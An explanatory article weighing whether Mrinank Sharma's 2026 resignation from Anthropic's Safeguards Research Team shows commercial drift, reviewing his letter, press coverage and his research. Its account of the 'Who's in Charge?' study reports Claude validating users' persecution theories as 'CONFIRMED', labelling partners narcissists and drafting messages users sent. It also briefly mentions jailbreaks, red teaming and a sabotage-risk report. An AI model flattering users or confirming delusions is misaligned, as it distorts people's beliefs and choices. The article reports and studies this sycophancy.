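# Mrinank Sharma's resignation as evidence that Anthropic drifted from its safety mission for commercial reasons

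## Who is Mrinank Sharma, and what did his resignation letter say?

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted on X a farewell letter to colleagues. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that people at the company face pressures "to set aside what matters most". Several news outlets interpreted the resignation as a sign that commercial interests were displacing Anthropic's safety mission.

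Their charge, called "commercial drift" here, is that the need for revenue and investment has led Anthropic to make choices its safety mission would otherwise have ruled out. A group of early OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to Claude, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them, and its stated mission is to help the world get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also has its own written rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on which safeguards each level of model capability requires.

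Anthropic's founders chose a legal form that lets the company sell products and raise money, so doing these things is not evidence of drift. Critics would need to show that the company would have made a specific decision differently if money had not been at stake.

### Sharma's work at Anthropic

Sharma came to Anthropic from academic machine learning, with a master's degree in engineering from Cambridge and a doctorate from Oxford, according to the Northeast Herald. He joined in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Sharma himself dates his move to San Francisco more loosely, to "two years ago". He had led the Safeguards Research Team since it started in early 2025, Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

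The team's remit bears on what Sharma was in a position to see. Anthropic announced the group on its Alignment Science blog after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The announcement lists ten people, including Sharma. The team was to work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), automated red teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weak points), and ways to monitor models both for misuse by people and for bad behaviour of their own. A larger Safeguards organization worked alongside the team and handled the operational work of building deployment infrastructure, putting safety mechanisms in place and maintaining user policies.

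Sharma therefore ran a research group whose results fed into live products. The announcement doesn't mention the group having any say over when a model ships, whom the company takes money from or which customers it serves. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* uses a job title that considerably overstates his role. He may well have heard about such decisions, and perhaps argued over them, but they were not part of his regular work.

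The letter lists work Sharma was glad to have done at Anthropic, including research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He was first author of a 2023 paper on the subject, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Researchers in this area worry that training on human approval can teach a model to prefer agreement and flattery to accuracy. Sharma also lists his work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and stresses that he helped put them "into production". He mentions writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. He is "especially proud" of recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" meant to help the company live up to its values. Unfortunately, he does not describe those mechanisms, which are the item on the list most relevant to whether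 Anthropic does as it promises.

### The last project

The final item is a study of how AI assistants "could make us less human or distort our humanity". That study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026, weeks before the resignation. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma led the project, ran all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the text. Miles McCain, also of Anthropic, gave technical help, and two outside researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, supervised.

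The paper is about situational disempowerment. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, nudge them into ranking economic need above a forest they in fact care about, or draft a public comment that they send even though it misstates their position.

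A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations where the harms were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of distortion. It also graded four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. When the team compared the grades with human labels, over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

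The potential for severe distortion of a user's picture of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusional belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic's summary of the research gives this as about 1 in 1,300, and puts severe distortion of value judgments at about 1 in 2,100 and of actions at about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

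The researchers calculate that, for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. Claude told some users in capital letters that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". It labelled people's partners narcissists after hearing only one side of the story, and wrote romantic messages that users appear to have sent word for word. Users had usually asked for such responses. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations there was evidence that someone had taken on a false belief, and in 0.018% that someone had acted against their own values, often with regret afterwards. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message do not always come back to tell the chatbot.

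The team also drew a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In a commercially relevant finding, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average where the transcript contained signs that a person had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. But people who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, unaware that anything was wrong.

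A company that trained its models simply to please users would then be training some of them to give disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this mechanism. Developers often train a preference model, a second system that learns to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores to steer the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them with a standard preference model. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so in this test the preference model neither amplified users' taste for such answers nor corrected for it.

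The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The paper does not conclude that the newer models caused the rise, which unfolded over months rather than at the moment of release. The mix of people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

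*Who's in Charge?* documents a real commercial temptation, since what users reward in the moment is sometimes bad for them. Sharma knew this in more detail than almost anyone when he wrote about pressures. But the study contains no evidence that Anthropic gave in to the temptation. Anthropic published it under its own name, and senior staff such as Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky commented on it. In its summary, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards mostly operate on single exchanges and may miss harms that build up over time. The paper later received a poster slot at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its publication is evidence against the claim that Anthropic buries awkward safety findings, though publishing a paper is easier than changing a popular product.

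### The letter, paragraph by paragraph

The letter drew more than 7 million views on X, according to The Deep Dive, but most readers have probably seen only two or three quoted phrases. Later the same week, Sharma reprinted the full text, with its four footnotes, in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a Substack post under the name mrinank. The letter is short, and the famous phrases read differently in context.

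The letter opens by announcing that he is leaving and that 9 February will be his last day. He then thanks his colleagues, saying that much at the company has inspired him and crediting them with "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good", a wish to contribute in a "high-integrity way", brilliance, and kindness. Goodbye letters are usually polite, so this praise shouldn't count for much. Still, he could have praised only their talent and warmth, and it would be odd for someone who thought the company had sold out to praise its staff's willingness to stand for what is good.

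Sharma begins the third paragraph with "I've achieved what I wanted to here" and then lists the work described above. Having achieved what he wanted is itself an ordinary reason for leaving.

The fourth paragraph is the one the newspapers quoted. Sharma writes that he keeps "reckoning with our situation" and that the world is in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises happening at once. A footnote gives two names some people use for this, "poly-crisis" and "meta-crisis", and recommends a book by David J. Temple, *First Principles and First Values*. Sharma adds that humanity seems to be nearing a threshold at which its wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world. This warning is about civilization, with AI as one part of it, and is not about Anthropic.

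He then adds a point about values, introduced with "Moreover". He writes that, again and again during his time at Anthropic, he noticed "how hard it is" for people to act on their values. He says he has seen this in himself, in society at large, and inside the company, whose people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

Nearly every argument since based on the letter rests on this passage, which supports the critics up to a point. Sharma says the pressures are constant, and he mentions them only in connection with the organization, not himself or society. "How hard it is" also suggests that the values were sometimes set aside, since people rarely write that way about a struggle they always win. But he does not say what the pressures are. His words would fit a need for revenue, but also a race with rival laboratories, demands from governments, deadlines, overwork, or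 the habit of letting urgent things crowd out important ones. That he finds the same failing in himself and in society counts somewhat against the reading that Anthropic has a special, money-driven problem, but does not rule it out.

Sharma doesn't name a product, investor, contract or decision in the letter or its footnotes. The words "money", "revenue" and "competition" do not appear.

Sharma states his decision in the fifth paragraph. He wants to contribute "in a way that feels fully in my integrity" and to explore the questions that feel essential to him, and he concludes, "For me, this means leaving." Critics of Anthropic can fairly point to the word "fully", which implies that staying had come to feel like less than full integrity. The rest of the paragraph draws on the poets David Whyte and Rilke for the idea of questions one has to live with. A footnote adds Mary Oliver's poem *The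 Journey*, which he recalls reading aloud to colleagues at a team retreat in August 2024.

In the sixth paragraph, Sharma says he does not know what comes next and wants to make room for it. He feels drawn to writing that puts "poetic truth alongside scientific truth" as equally valid ways of knowing, hopes to explore a poetry degree, and wants to do more facilitation, coaching, community building and group work. He mentions "courageous speech" in the same sentence as the poetry degree, though some may take the phrase as a hint of disclosures to come. He announces no move to a rival laboratory and no campaign. The letter closes with renewed thanks and a William Stafford poem about a thread that a person follows through life and never lets go of.

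The Independent also quoted Sharma about "letting myself become invisible" for a while, and other outlets reported that he was moving back to the UK. Neither statement is in the Substack copy of the letter, so both presumably come from something else he posted at the time.

Judging by the January study, the poetry in Sharma's letter reflected interests he already had, rather than a sudden turn or a coded message. The paper, a quantitative study of chatbot logs, cites the same Temple book and thanks the same meditation teacher, Rob Burbea, whose language of "ways of knowing" Sharma borrows in the letter. It also takes the term "valueception", the capacity to sense directly what matters, from the psychiatrist and writer Iain McGilchrist. Around the time of the resignation, Sharma sent McGilchrist the paper with a message, quoted in McGilchrist's *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank*, explaining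 that he was investigating how AI assistants could "limit people's abilities to valuecept". He had been bringing these concerns into his technical work for some time before he left to pursue them elsewhere. That history makes a personal reason for leaving more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the pressures he mentions in the letter, and he may have left for both reasons.

### Two documents nobody outside has read

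The most interesting line in the letter for testing the charge of drift is the footnote to the word "most", in the clause about pressures within the organization. Sharma says there that he wrote about this "in greater detail" in two documents. The first is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the second is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He says he would like to share them, but internal confidentiality agreements prevent it.

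Sharma had written a detailed version of the vague sentence while still at the company, and not for the public, which makes his concerns harder to dismiss as a mood. The title of the second document, which proposes strengthening the safety mission through accountability, also suggests he thought that the mission needed strengthening and that accountability fell short.

The titles reveal little else, and neither mentions money, customers or investors. The first sounds like a paper on how to plan when nobody knows how dangerous AI will turn out to be, a topic that would matter just as much to a safety researcher at a charity. The second could be a list of broken promises or a constructive memo about who should see which test results. Memos of the latter kind are routine in organizations that work reasonably well, and Sharma's proud mention of "internal transparency mechanisms" in his letter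 suggests that at least some of what he wanted got built.

The documents' confidentiality is weak evidence too. Companies commonly bar staff from releasing internal papers, and an AI developer may do so for security as well as to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic could release the documents or let Sharma do so, which would probably settle more than close reading of his letter. For now, outsiders know that a senior researcher had specific concerns about how the organization upheld its safety mission, but not whether those concerns involved commercial pressure.

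In the note above the Substack copy of his letter, Sharma neither endorsed nor corrected the commercial reading, which was by then widespread in the press. He wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a quiet spell, and had not expected the letter to travel so far or to bring invitations from podcasts and news programmes. He said there was "a lot" he wanted to share, but the week had taught him that words have weight, and for now he would keep to his original intention and enter "a period of silence to rest, reflect, and integrate". He ended the note by telling readers, "You'll hear from me soon."

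## How did news outlets link the resignation to commercialization?

Sharma named no product, investor or contract in his letter, so most journalists who tied his departure to money relied on Anthropic's recent business news or on what other people had said on leaving OpenAI. Their choices mattered because many people probably learned of the letter from an article about it. The letter's own audience was fairly modest at first. Fortune (2026) later counted roughly 1 million views on X in 48 hours.

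### The open accusation

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* made the charge most directly. The technology news site wrote that Anthropic was starting to feel "the OpenAI effect", with growing commercialization and the need to raise billions of dollars forcing it into compromises. As examples, it listed accepting money from authoritarian regimes, working with the US Department of Defense and Palantir (a data-analysis company with military customers), and praising Donald Trump. It said Sharma's farewell post "suggests Anthropic has drifted away from its founding principles" and quoted his sentence about pressures as support.

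Sharma mentions none of these compromises, and The Decoder doesn't claim that he does. It lists them in one sentence and starts the next with "Now Mrinank Sharma", which leaves readers to assume that he resigned because of them. The only source it credits is his post on X, so its account of why he left isn't based on an interview or internal document. Even if the examples are all true and damning, Sharma could have left for other reasons.

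The idea of drift is also an addition, since drift is a change over time and Sharma does not describe one. He writes that he saw how hard it is to act on values "throughout my time here", which began in 2023, and he doesn't suggest that it was getting harder. Nor does he mention founding principles. His description is as consistent with a company that has always struggled to live by its values as with one whose values are "declining", the word in the headline. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, a Scripps News report, also added a change over time when it paraphrased Sharma as writing that it "had become difficult" to make sure principles guided actions.

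### An argument by comparison

Semafor's short item of 11 February, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), reports the resignation, then recalls that Anthropic was founded with the explicit goal of safe AI and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos that AI was advancing too fast. Although it does not accuse Anthropic of anything, it ends by noting that two key members of OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, which worked on how to steer very capable AI, quit in 2024, saying that OpenAI emphasized financial gain over reducing the dangers.

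That is the item's only reference to money, and it concerns a different company. Semafor doesn't mention Claude Opus 4.6 (the model Anthropic had just released), Anthropic's valuation, Palantir or investment from the Gulf, so it can't be cited as linking any of them to the resignation. It bases its case on Sharma's resemblance to the people who left OpenAI. They had similar jobs and were similarly alarmed, but their allegations were much less alike. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line Fortune reprinted, but Sharma wrote nothing as definite about Anthropic.

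Semafor also changed who was under pressure. In its version, Sharma said that "the safety team" constantly faces pressures to set aside what matters most. In the full letter, which Hawley (2026) reproduced in *A 'World in Peril'*, Sharma wrote "within the organization, where we constantly face pressures". Semafor's wording suggests that commercial managers were pressuring researchers, while Sharma's includes the managers, and perhaps Amodei, among those under pressure.

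The same sentence in the item describes Sharma as "citing concerns about bioterrorism and other risks", which suggests that these concerns explain the pressures. In the letter, Sharma says he helped build defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and names bioweapons as one of the world's perils, but he doesn't connect either to what happened inside Anthropic.

### The new model and the $350 billion

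Anthropic released Opus 4.6 days before Sharma left, while it was seeking new investment at a reported valuation of $350 billion. Four outlets mentioned one or both facts alongside the resignation, but their reports fall into two pairs, and the reports in each pair seem less independent of each other than they did at first.

Business Today, an Indian magazine, called the timing "notable" and described a company moving from "safety-first" laboratory to commercial powerhouse. It also carried the most specific safety accusation in the coverage, writing that unnamed "industry observers" suggested a push to "ship fast", to satisfy investors and keep up with OpenAI, may have compromised the safety protocols that Sharma's team was responsible for maintaining. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) reported almost the same idea but attributed it to "online users speculating". It quoted two X users. One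 thought that safety staff who keep losing internal arguments to growth eventually give up and leave, and the other guessed at pressure from investors. NDTV gives no sign that either had worked at Anthropic. Readers can't check whether Business Today's "industry observers" were people of this kind, but if they were, the accusation began as guesswork on social media.

NDTV also made a stronger claim than the letter did. It paraphrased Sharma as saying that "constant pressure meant setting aside what mattered the most to him". Sharma wrote of pressures to set things aside, without saying in that passage that anyone gave in to them.

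Both outlets also mentioned two other people who had recently left, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur. NDTV presented them as further losses from the safety side, though its own report said Mehta worked in research and development. Mehta and Neyshabur both said they had left to "start something new". Hawley mentions a third person, Dylan Scandinaro, who was a safety researcher. Scandinaro went to OpenAI to become its head of preparedness, which doesn't fit well with leaving to escape commercial pressure.

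In *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, a story for the British radio station LBC, Elliott noted that Sharma left a week after "the $350 billion company" released Opus 4.6. Elliott wrote that despite Amodei's warnings about AI, Anthropic had "ploughed ahead" with ever more powerful bots while raising more than $20 billion and reportedly preparing to list its shares. He also wrote that Sharma was leaving "because he faced" the pressures. Sharma doesn't quite say that, but he includes the pressures among the things that made him feel it was time to go.

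Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* mentions the same model, valuation, fundraising and listing. Both articles misquote the letter's "interconnected crises" as "interconnected crisis", and both quote praise for Sharma from Ethan Perez, a colleague at Anthropic. Eastern Eye credits that praise to The Telegraph, which may well be the source of much of the shared material. The two articles shouldn't count as independent judgments that the launch or the money mattered.

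Reports gave different valuations for Anthropic. Hawley put it at $183 billion, Business Today and NDTV described $350 billion as a figure under discussion, and the two British reports stated that figure as fact. Within days, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new investment, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). All of these valuations show that investors expected Anthropic to make a great deal of money, but not what, if anything, the company gave up to reach them.

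The timing is also weak evidence of a link. Large AI companies release models and raise money so often that a resignation in almost any month will fall close to some business news. Sharma's last research project had also just come out, and he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. None of the four outlets offered that as an explanation for when he left.

### Several exits, one story

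Sharma resigned in the same week as several people at other AI companies, and some journalists wrote about them together. CNN (2026) described the departures of 11 February and the preceding days in the context of a race by OpenAI and Anthropic toward IPOs (first sales of shares to the public). It wrote that Sharma made "only vague references to Anthropic" and did not say why he was leaving. The explicit commercial complaint in the article came from Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. It was unclear why two co-founders had left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

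Shorter articles were somewhat less careful. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) included Sharma among researchers and executives who were warning about, among other things, companies "moving too fast in the race to monetize" AI, though its next paragraph noted that he had given no reason for leaving. It also repeated CNN's mistake of dating the letter to Tuesday (9 February was a Monday), which suggests that it relied on CNN's article. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four top figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who had been "loud quitting" within a week, and mentioned Einstein's remorse over the atomic bomb.

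ABC15 wrote that the exits raised "fresh questions" about whether commercial pressures were starting to outweigh safety commitments. That was a fair summary of Hitzig's essay about OpenAI, in which she argued that an advertising business would give the company reasons to manipulate its users. But the report's only source on Anthropic was Sharma's letter, and it didn't quote the clause about pressures, so it in effect attributed Hitzig's reason for leaving to Sharma too.

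### Too vague to accuse anyone

Other writers thought the letter was too vague to support much. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* described Sharma as deeply concerned about "something" and spent several sentences on the strange background of the book in his footnote. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* joked that perhaps his stock had just vested. Landymore, of the technology site Futurism, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and observed that public resignations in AI are often advertisements for the person leaving or for a new company, but couldn't see how a poetry degree fit that pattern.

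All three outlets still saw the resignation as critical of Anthropic. Gizmodo wrote that Sharma "seemed to suggest" that the company was not living up to its image as the "good" AI company. Landymore saw hints of internal tension over safety and noted that the resignation followed a stock market fall that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's new tool for office work, had helped set off. PC Gamer came closest to a commercial explanation, describing an "incendiary implication" that Anthropic may be departing from its principles to compete. Competition is a reasonable guess about the source of the pressures, but Anthropic could be competing for something other than revenue.

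The most thorough sceptical coverage was South First's opinion piece of 12 February, *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026). It pointed out that the letter doesn't contain "a single concrete allegation", and argued that this helped it spread because people could "project their priors onto it". The piece was mainly about a different coincidence. On 10 February, the day after Sharma left, Anthropic published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had committed to such reports when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, though the timing could suggest that it rushed this one out in response to the resignation. South First concluded that the public evidence did not support a causal story, and the outlets that linked the resignation to the Opus 4.6 launch had no better evidence for a causal connection.

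The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reported the resignation without mentioning Anthropic's finances. It quoted the passage about values and pressures at length, though it did also mention the OpenAI researcher who had left over advertising.

### Three versions of the claim

The idea that commerce is displacing safety at Anthropic can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

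The mildest version of the claim is that Anthropic has become more commercial. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Amodei himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". In the same interview, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 17 February without mentioning Sharma, Amodei spoke of trying to keep up a tenfold growth in revenue "while also keeping our values". He added that the company's safety work, which he thought exceeded that of its competitors, made the pressure harder to bear. The interview is better evidence of commercial pressure than anything in Sharma's letter, but it doesn't show that Anthropic drifted from its safety mission as a result.

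A stronger version of the claim is that commercial interests changed particular safety decisions. For example, Anthropic would have cut a test short or weakened a safeguard to save time or money. Commercial drift, as used here, requires such a change.

The strongest version of the criticism is that Anthropic has abandoned its mission and now uses safety mainly as branding. To prove that, a critic would need to show a pattern rather than one bad decision, and explain any occasions when the company chose safety even when that significantly hurt its own interests.

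| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Taken from the letter | Added | What its words commit it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Undated | Values and pressures | Authoritarian money, defence work, praise for Trump, OpenAI exits | Changed decisions |
| Semafor | 11 February | Peril; pressures on "the safety team" | OpenAI exits over financial gain | Nothing about Anthropic's commerce |
| Business Today | Undated | Peril, values and pressures | Opus 4.6, $350 billion, unnamed observers | Commercial growth; changed decisions as hearsay |
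| NDTV | Undated | Peril, values and pressures | Opus 4.6, $350 billion, posts on X | Changed decisions as speculation |
| Elliott, LBC | Undated | Peril; pressures as the reason for leaving | Opus 4.6, $350 billion, fundraising, listing | Commercial growth |
| Eastern Eye | Undated | Peril and pressures | The same business details, xAI exits | Commercial growth |
| CNN | 11 February | Peril and values | Coming IPOs, OpenAI and xAI exits | Commercial growth across the industry |
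| ABC15 | Undated | Peril and values | OpenAI advertising | Changed decisions as a question |
| Gizmodo | Undated | Peril, values and pressures | Background of the book Sharma cites | A gap between image and conduct, cause unstated |
| Landymore, Futurism | Undated | Peril, values and pressures | Market fall, OpenAI exits | Internal tension, cause unstated |
| PC Gamer | Undated | Peril, values and pressures | Competition | Changed decisions as an implication |
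| South First | 12 February | Values and pressures | Sabotage report | No charge |

Only The Decoder asserts in its own voice that commercial need has changed what Anthropic does. Its examples are decisions about investors, customers and politics, not about how the company tests, releases or safeguards its models. These decisions would count as commercial drift only if the safety mission ruled them out. One could argue, for instance, that money from an authoritarian government might buy influence over how Anthropic uses its technology, but The Decoder does not make that argument.

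No outlet claims that Anthropic has abandoned its mission. The Decoder comes closest with "drifted away from its founding principles", which it presents as Sharma's suggestion. Other outlets hedge the stronger accusations with "may have", "speculating" or "raising fresh questions". Hedging is appropriate when the evidence is thin, but here it allowed a serious accusation to spread even though almost no one was willing to make it.

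In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks, who was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic. Marks wrote that AI companies keep building systems they believe could cause human extinction, and named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as causes. The statement is about the whole industry, but it is far more explicit about the role of money than Sharma's letter is.

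### Critics before 2026

The charge predates Sharma's resignation. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, about the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Lovely reported that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under level 3 protections, although its policy at the time did not publicly define level 4.

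A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. After publication, the company added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for level 4, meaning the abilities that trigger that level's safeguards. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was nearing those thresholds, and that these tests were still missing.

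This claim is about changed decisions, and it is much easier to test than a sentence about pressures because anyone can look up the written promise, the date and the model. Lovely could not show that money was the reason. The closest the article comes to a motive is a remark from an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who said in February 2024 that voluntary rules work only for a time, and that competitive pressures take over as AI approaches human level.

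Other critics, many of them in the AI safety community that had supported Anthropic at the start, argued more broadly that the company had given early backers the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capability, then pushed it. They also accused it of lobbying to weaken regulation. Some went further and argued that Anthropic's founders had been racing to build more capable AI since their days at OpenAI, which would mean the company had never put safety first and so had not drifted.

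## How did Anthropic respond?

Anthropic's only public response to the resignation appears to be a short statement to CNN, which CNN paraphrased rather than quoted. The company said it was grateful for Sharma's work advancing AI safety research. It also noted that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

The correction was fair. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* gave him the wrong job in its headline, though the article named the right team. Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* made the same mistake and also called him "Head of AI Security". The headline of Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* was closer, but "Anthropic Safeguards head" put him in charge of the whole Safeguards organization rather than its research team. The Decoder got his title right but described his team as "the group responsible for keeping AI models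 safe", which implied that no other team did this work. Sharma himself had claimed only to lead the Safeguards Research Team, so Anthropic was correcting the press and not him.

### Who was in charge of safeguards?

The head of safeguards was almost certainly Dave Orr. Around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had hired Orr from Google, where he had led the effort to build language models into Google Assistant. He succeeded Vinay Rao, who had left in April for a non-profit that develops online safety tools. Rao had led the development of Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse of its models and enforcing the rules against it, according to the profile *Vinay Rao* in Tech Policy Press. Orr still held the post when TIME investigated Anthropic in 2026, judging by a summary in Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*.

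Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the department's specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Others ran other parts of the safety work. Logan Graham led the frontier red team, which studies what new models could do in the worst case, and Jan Leike co-led research on alignment, the problem of getting models to behave as intended. It is less clear whether anyone was "head of safety". The Information called Orr "safety lead", but his department did not cover all of this work either.

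Orr was not much more reassuring than Sharma. He compared the work to driving along a cliff road where a mistake is fatal, and added, "Now we're driving at 75 instead of 25." Nothing in Sharma's letter is as definite about speed. In the lines Hvylya quotes, Orr did not blame money for the acceleration.

Anthropic's correction limits what the resignation can show about product launches. But the credibility of Sharma's statement about pressures does not depend on his job title. He had worked at the company for about two and a half years, long enough to notice how people there made decisions.

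### What the company left unanswered

At least in CNN's account, Anthropic did not address that sentence, respond to the charge of drift, or mention the two internal documents that Sharma cites in his footnote. Without releasing the documents, it could have said, for instance, whether it had adopted any of his proposals on transparency and accountability.

Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of a problem. Employers seldom discuss a departing employee's concerns in public, and Sharma had made no specific accusation that Anthropic could rebut. The company said more after another researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused it more bluntly of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. One employee, Evan Hubinger, also replied publicly to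 that resignation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In Sharma's case, the closest a colleague came to a public reply was Ethan Perez's praise, which two British outlets quoted, and no executive seems to have answered him by name.

### Amodei on commercial pressure

That week, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values was "just incredible". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the interview in Fortune under a headline in which Amodei "admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits".

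The article quotes Amodei accurately but leaves out the question he was answering. Patel had asked whether AI coding tools make programmers more productive, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with the tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", and he offered the commercial pressure as a reason to believe him. He said a company in that position has "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not". The question was not about safety or Sharma, and Amodei gave no example of safety and profit conflicting.

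Fortune's headline is therefore an interpretation, but it has some basis. Amodei did describe keeping the company's values as something that takes effort. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes an earlier remark by Amodei that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

Another passage in the interview may be more useful to critics, because it suggests that Anthropic was trying to do more than survive. Amodei told Patel that the company was "doing everything we can" to make revenue grow twenty or thirty times a year instead of ten.

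Part of the explanation is that Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two before it can use it. Amodei imagined buying $1 trillion worth a year in the expectation of equal revenue. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He said this was why Anthropic was buying a good deal less. Even so, each large order commits the company to meeting a sales forecast, so some of the commercial pressure comes from its own earlier decisions.

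Amodei confirmed the commercial pressure but did not say whether it had changed any decision. A company can face pressure without giving in to it. Suppose a model is due to launch on Monday and an important safety test will not finish until Thursday. The company gives in to the pressure only if it launches on Monday and would have waited had money not been at stake.

In February 2025, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days over a safety concern. According to Hvylya's retelling of TIME's account, a controlled trial had indicated that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons, and five members of the red team studied the data for hours without reaching a firm conclusion. Anthropic put safety ahead of the release date, but the delay was short, and Hvylya does not explain what finally persuaded the company that the model was safe to release.

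Amodei has offered other examples of putting values before profit. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic invested early in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, although the work "had no commercial value". In a January 2026 essay excerpted by Lockwood, he wrote that the company's system cards, the reports on tests and risks published with each model, often run to hundreds of pages and take effort that could have gone into "maximal commercial advantage". These are real costs, but a company can pay for research and long reports without ever giving up a sale because of them, so a decision to delay or withhold a product is better evidence that it puts values first.

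Sharma never said that the pressures in his letter were commercial, but within days his chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the interview that at least some pressures at Anthropic were. This makes the commercial reading of the letter more plausible, but it does not establish that the two men had the same pressures in mind. Amodei may also have been happy to mention a burden that makes Anthropic look more conscientious than its rivals. He was still discussing pressure in June, when he told Bloomberg about responding to it rationally, according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

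### Why Anthropic says it needs to make money

Anthropic had a general answer to the charge of commercialism long before Sharma left. It set out its strategy in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, and its leaders have defended that strategy many times since. They argue that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, which are extremely expensive to build, and that a careful company that succeeds can influence its rivals and governments.

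If this is right, then raising money and selling Claude serve the mission, and much of what critics call drift was always the plan. But Anthropic could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any profitable decision, because more money can always pay for more safety research. The defence is useful only if Anthropic can also say what it would refuse to do for money.

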